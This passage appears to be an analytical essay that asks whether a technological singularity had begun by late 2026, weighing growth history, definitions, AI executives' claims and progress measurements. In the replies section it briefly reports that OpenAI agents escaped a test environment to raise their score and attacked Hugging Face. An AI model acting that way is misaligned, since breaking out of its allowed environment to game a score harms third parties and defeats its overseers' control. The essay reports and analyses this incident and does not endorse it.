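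Hanson noticed that industry and farming also helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm equipment. He tentatively suggested that science was the underlying cause of the new growth mode. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. World output reached that 15-year doubling time about two hundred years later.

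World growth became explosive for a time, because the time the world economy took to double fell from about 100 years to about 15. Growth in the richest countries has been steadier. In the United States, for example, income per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. Much of the world's acceleration came from faster population growth and from other countries catching up.

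Productivity may not even grow at a steady percentage rate. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries. If these papers are right, technological progress sped up a few times but did not keep accelerating in between.

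Few people foresaw the industrial revolution. In 1798, Malthus argued that population growth would keep most people poor, just as Britain was beginning to become an exception. How far ahead people could see while the change was happening is a better test of a singularity than how bewildering the result would seem to someone from many centuries earlier. Hanson makes the latter comparison on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he repeats his claim that a merchant from ancient Rome would find today's economy as bewildering as a caveman would have found Rome's.

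A British weaver who trained his son on the handloom in 1810 was preparing him for a trade that power looms had largely destroyed by 1850. But many farm families elsewhere could still plan for their children much as before. So the industrial revolution meets the first condition clearly, the second for about two centuries, and the third only for some people. It comes closer to a singularity than the farming revolution does, but falls short of the full definition.

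### A new level of organisation

Some writers define a singularity by a change in how a system is organised, regardless of how fast the change happens. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist, used the term "metasystem transition" for the appearance of a new level of control over systems that had been separate. In Sandberg's description, the control is rudimentary at first and mainly coordinates the parts. Later the parts specialise and the control becomes more effective.

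The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry studied steps in evolution in which separate living things became parts of a larger whole. Single cells joined to form animals with many kinds of cells, and some animals formed societies. The parts remain different from one another but often come to depend on the whole, as a skin cell depends on the body.

Both revolutions fit this description. A potter in an early city ate grain that other people grew, and officials organised its storage and distribution. A factory worker who makes one part of an engine depends on managers, suppliers and banks. Farming changed who depended on whom even where it left people no richer, so this view accounts for a change that growth rates don't measure.

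The idea is much vaguer about what counts as a level. A village, a city and an empire could be three transitions or one, and there is no way to tell in which decade Britain completed its transition. Sandberg notes that a transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts behave. He also asks whether similar circumstances would lead to similar forms of organisation. If they would, people could predict a transition from earlier cases, so it might fail the unpredictability condition.

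The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen adds a reason for such transitions to speed up. People leave solutions where others can find them, such as in books or on the web. A better medium spreads solutions faster, and some of those solutions improve the medium. He expects this to turn humanity into a kind of global organism fairly soon. A version of his argument uses a population model with a finite-time singularity. Population growth slowed in the 1970s, which supporters could interpret as parents having fewer children and investing more in each. That may be true, but if both rapid and slowing growth fit the theory, population figures are a weak test of it.

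### Must a singularity be unique, sudden or irreversible?

The three conditions allow for more than one singularity. Technologies could reinforce one another, grow explosively until they met a limit, and do so again centuries later, so whether this has already happened is a historical question. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the arrival of superintelligence, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones. Chaisson measures complexity by the flow of energy through a system, which lets him compare galaxies, animals and aeroplanes on one scale. On a scale that long, almost any single step looks small, even one that ended human control of the future.

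Whether a change is sudden depends on what we compare it with. Hanson compares each switch with the previous doubling time, so a switch that takes three thousand years can count as sudden. That is useful for comparing growth modes, but for people who have to prepare, the better comparison is with a human lifetime or the time it takes to pass a law. Neither became 150 times shorter when the economy sped up. Eden allows a singularity to last from a few hours to several decades. Both revolutions were too slow by that standard, though an explosion can begin slowly and end very fast.

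Eden also compares a singularity to crossing the edge of a black hole, a point of no return. The shift to farming was similarly hard to reverse. By DeLong's round figures, the population grew from 10,000 foragers to 200 million farmers. Foraging could not have fed that many people, so most of them could not have gone back to it, even if their foraging ancestors had lived better.

But a change in how people live can be irreversible even if the growth that produced it isn't. World population growth has slowed since about 1970, but people haven't gone back to living as they did in 1750. Roodman's model also allows for a collapse after an explosion, for example if people use up a resource they can't replace. People might then lose most of what the explosion had brought, but the earlier growth would still count as an explosion.

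## Had a singularity begun by 2026?

No singularity had begun by late November 2026, judged by the three conditions. AI was speeding up some research, including research on AI, so breakthroughs were interacting to some extent. Measurements showed very fast progress but no explosion, and nobody had measured unpredictability well enough to judge it. Several leaders of AI companies said that a singularity had begun, and some of them had a reasonable argument under the looser meanings they had in mind.

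### The claims

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that AI tools were already helping researchers to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves itself or designs its successor, but said it wasn't the same as a system updating its own code with no human help. He also described two other feedback loops. Money from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

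Altman expected a gentle singularity because he thought people would get used to each new wonder. In the 2030s, he predicted, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became abundant. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve." An exponential curve looks like that from every point along it, so his essay describes something closer to Kurzweil's long curve than to an explosion in which doubling times keep shrinking.

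Altman was less careful a year later, when he said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He said that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, had made the claim first. In January 2026 he posted that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to another user's list of recent events, which Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* reproduces. Three of the five items were results in mathematics, and the other two concerned computer security, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging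 Face, which hosts AI models. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* says that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, but Musk's July post came three days before Altman's podcast remark of 25 July.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May 2026 he said that people would look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in full by againstmoloch, *AI Radar #27*). Foothills come before a mountain, so Hassabis was predicting a singularity that had not yet begun. Shivam places the remark after Google's developer conference, while Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, places it on a Stanford podcast, so Hassabis may have used the phrase more than once.

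That August, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here." According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he argued that better AI helps researchers make discoveries, which improve technology and infrastructure, and that better infrastructure makes it possible to build more capable AI. This is the most complete feedback loop in any of the claims, and it is close to the interaction condition.

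But Clark didn't think that AI could yet improve itself without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May he had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. His two statements are consistent only if a singularity can begin years before AI takes over the work of improving AI.

### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell reasoned that a runaway could hardly have started if that was still nearly two years away. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid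 progress is not itself the singularity."

Russell's point counts strongly against a singularity in Good's sense, but less against one in the sense used in Altman's essay, where machines only have to help.

Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while at work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes the same objection. This lack would certainly limit an AI system as a researcher, but it wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because improvement can also pass from one model to the next. Good's scenario needs each machine to design a better one, which it could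 do without learning anything after its training ended.

Other replies were about whether AI has goals of its own. They came after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in pursuit of a better score. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, took the attack as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control" and agreed with Altman. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were trying to finish a task people had assigned. OpenAI could still shut them down. In an email to Live Science for *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge blamed poor configuration.

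Jackson and Crowcroft give good reasons to doubt that the attack was the start of a singularity. But a machine's lack of independent goals doesn't rule one out. I. J. Good hoped that his ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a completely obedient machine could set off an intelligence explosion if its owners kept asking it to design a better machine. A dangerous loss of control could also happen while technology advanced at an ordinary pace.

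Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said that nobody making the claim had defined the term. That was broadly fair in the summer. Even the Collisons called it "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In October, Clark defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but he dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, so people who similarly benefit from enthusiasm about AI disagreed about whether a singularity had begun.

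### Was progress exploding?

An explosion requires doubling times that keep getting shorter, so checking for one requires repeated measurements of the same quantity. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Shivam reports that it rose from about four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in about 23 months, or one every three months.

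METR's longer record, which starts in 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the figure since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were about four months. So the doubling time fell by roughly half around 2024. It would keep falling if growth were explosive. These estimates don't show that, though two or three years of data would reveal only a fairly strong explosion.

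The measure becomes unreliable at the long horizons where it would be most useful. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested by then was at 16 hours or more. If horizons stood at 12 hours in February and kept doubling every three months, they would reach 96 hours in November. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, they would pass 96 hours in September. METR could not have distinguished these two cases with its current tasks.

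Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then, the score has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 to 15 points a year. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

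A model that scores 160 on this index isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C. The index therefore has no doubling time, and a steady gain in points is compatible with usefulness that grows steadily, exponentially or faster. But the steady gain is evidence against a recent change of pace, because a feedback loop that was getting stronger in 2026 should probably have made scores rise faster.

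Shivam cites Forbes figures showing that the gaps between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. If they had kept shrinking at that rate, the next two would have been about 29 and 12 days, but the gaps averaged roughly 60 days in 2026. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release models more often by improving each one less, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

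Economic forecasts were more modest than the language around them. In his October lecture, Clark discussed an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from $30.77 trillion. Growth would average a little over 9 per cent a year over four years, a rate that would double the economy in just under eight years. That would be an extraordinary boom, but steady growth at 9 per cent is only exponential, and Hanson's next growth mode would double output in weeks.

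On the evidence of late 2026, then, the explosion condition had not been met. Progress had sped up greatly once and then stayed fast. This fits Max More's prediction of a surge better than it fits a singularity. But it also fits the early, exponential part of Kendiukhov's model, so an explosion could still follow.

### Did the breakthroughs speed one another up?

The most detailed evidence on the feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which has measured its own work. Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has confirmed them. In the same work it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its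 progress.

These two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the research instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be about 35 per cent faster. Claude would have to do half of the work for the pace to double. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

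Anthropic's other experiments show that AI helps more with some parts of research than others. In one test, an Anthropic model sped up code that trains AI models by about 52 times on average, compared with about four times for a skilled human. In another, a group of Claude agents worked on an open research problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring it. Anthropic said that its models still had large weaknesses in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable."

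If an AI system can solve any clearly scored problem in an afternoon, progress depends on how quickly researchers can find good problems and good ways to score solutions.

A similar bottleneck appears in ordinary software work. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is only one step in making a program that people want, so speeding it up greatly can have a modest effect on releases. For illustration, if coding had taken 36 per cent of the work behind each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by just 30 per cent.

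The best evidence of interaction between fields comes from mathematics. In slides published by the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek lists rapid scientific progress outside AI as a symptom of a take-off. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. In October OpenAI published 722 papers that were written by an unreleased model and addressed more than 370 open problems.

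Interaction must also go both ways. Bauschard (2026) argues in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that it does, because AI now produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. His best example is matrix multiplication, the basic operation in modern AI. For large matrices, the number of steps needed grows as a power of the matrix's size. In October, OpenAI released a proof that this power is at most 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37, and independent mathematicians have since written it up and extended it.

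This looks like a feedback loop, since AI would be reducing the work in its own most common calculation, but the practical gain may be small or zero. Doubling a matrix's size multiplied the work by about 5.2 under the old record and by about 4.8 under the new one, but these figures apply only when matrices become enormous. A method that is faster at that scale can still be slower at the sizes AI companies use, because the proof doesn't limit how much fixed work the method adds. The result is brilliant mathematics, but it remains only a possible contribution to AI until an engineer uses the method to train a model faster.

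People have become a bottleneck even in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. Some mathematicians told Fortune that they would need months or perhaps years to work through OpenAI's proofs.

The growth in new businesses is another sign of change, but a weaker sign of a feedback loop. Stripe told Kahn that sign-ups in 2026 rose by 50 per cent in a year, and that the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. One-person firms in the United States have increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. If most of these firms sell ordinary goods and services, they are closer to spinoffs than to research tools. Their payments to AI companies still help fund the next models, which is the financial feedback loop Altman described.

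So the interaction condition was met, but only weakly. AI was helping people improve AI and was producing results in another science. Nobody had shown that the benefits returning to AI were large enough to raise the overall growth rate.

### Did forecasts stop working?

Some forecasts did well, including one in Altman's 2025 essay that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." The year's results in mathematics support that prediction. His other dated forecast, that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, was still open. Altman had an advantage over most forecasters because he was partly describing his own company's plans.

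Simple trends did worse but still had some use. In early 2025 the best model on METR's measure had a time horizon of about an hour. If that had continued to double every seven months, it would have reached 3.3 hours by early 2026. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 8 hours. The actual figure was about 12 hours. The seven-month forecast was therefore too low by a factor of almost four, and it placed the 12-hour mark about thirteen months too late. Someone planning a school curriculum could tolerate an error of that size, but someone defending a power grid against AI-assisted hackers might not be able to.

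Experts have tended to predict slower AI progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from specialists and from people with outstanding records in prediction contests, says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An error in a consistent direction is less serious than a random one, because a forecaster who notices it can correct for it.

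The longer forecasts are much less settled. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, cited by Vesti.bg, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The forecast moved so far in one year that the earlier date can't have contained much information.

Groups of forecasters also disagree with one another. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. When the summer list of questions came out, the forecast date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was October 2032. Part of the gap comes from different definitions.

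These forecasts are all about what AI can do, but the unpredictability condition is about its effects, which people may overestimate. Marcus points to employers who boast about replacing staff with AI and later quietly hire people again. They expected too much change too soon, in the same years when experts expected too little from the models. Anyone who had predicted the 180 per cent rise in coding and assumed that software releases would follow would have made the same mistake as the employers.

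Vinge warned, according to Live Science, that the event that set off a singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. OpenAI evidently didn't expect its agents to attack Hugging Face. But engineers have always had unexpected accidents, so a surprise alone is weak evidence that the prediction horizon is moving closer.

The unpredictability condition was unmeasured in 2026. Measuring it would require a long record of forecasts about effects such as employment, prices and laws, but most of the forecasts available then were too recent or concerned test scores. A forecaster who competed in a Metaculus tournament that summer wrote in his newsletter, Telling the Future, that he didn't know whether we were approaching a singularity.

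### How the answer changes with the definition

| Whose meaning | What it requires | Had it begun by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The three conditions | Breakthroughs that reinforce one another, grow explosively and have unpredictable effects | No. Interaction was weakly met, explosion unmet and unpredictability unmeasured |
| Good | Machines better than any human at designing machines | No |
| Vinge in 1993 | Superhuman minds that set off a runaway | No |
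| Vinge in 1998 | Superhuman intelligence, and progress that is harder to understand | Doubtful |
| Kurzweil | Very fast, deep change on a long curve, with people and machines merging around 2045 | Arguably under way, with the merger still far off |
| Hanson | A sharp fall in the time the economy takes to double | No |
| Altman in 2025 | Gradual change in which AI helps to improve AI | Yes |
| Clark | AI that speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | In mathematics, perhaps |

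Whether a singularity had begun by 2026 is in doubt only under Vinge's later view, because the answer depends on how much a mind must be able to do to count as superhuman. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney wrote that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks" and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If Vinge meant a mind that surpasses ours at every task, nobody had built one by 2026.

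Clark quoted Vinge in support of his own definition, but it matches only what Vinge said about speed, which Vinge had come to regard as a plausible side effect. Vinge cared more about whether people could understand what was happening. The mathematicians reading OpenAI's proofs had far too much to read, and some of them grieved over it. In Vinge's comparison, though, they were closer to Mark Twain than to the goldfish, because those who expected to spend months or years on the work also expected to understand it in the end.
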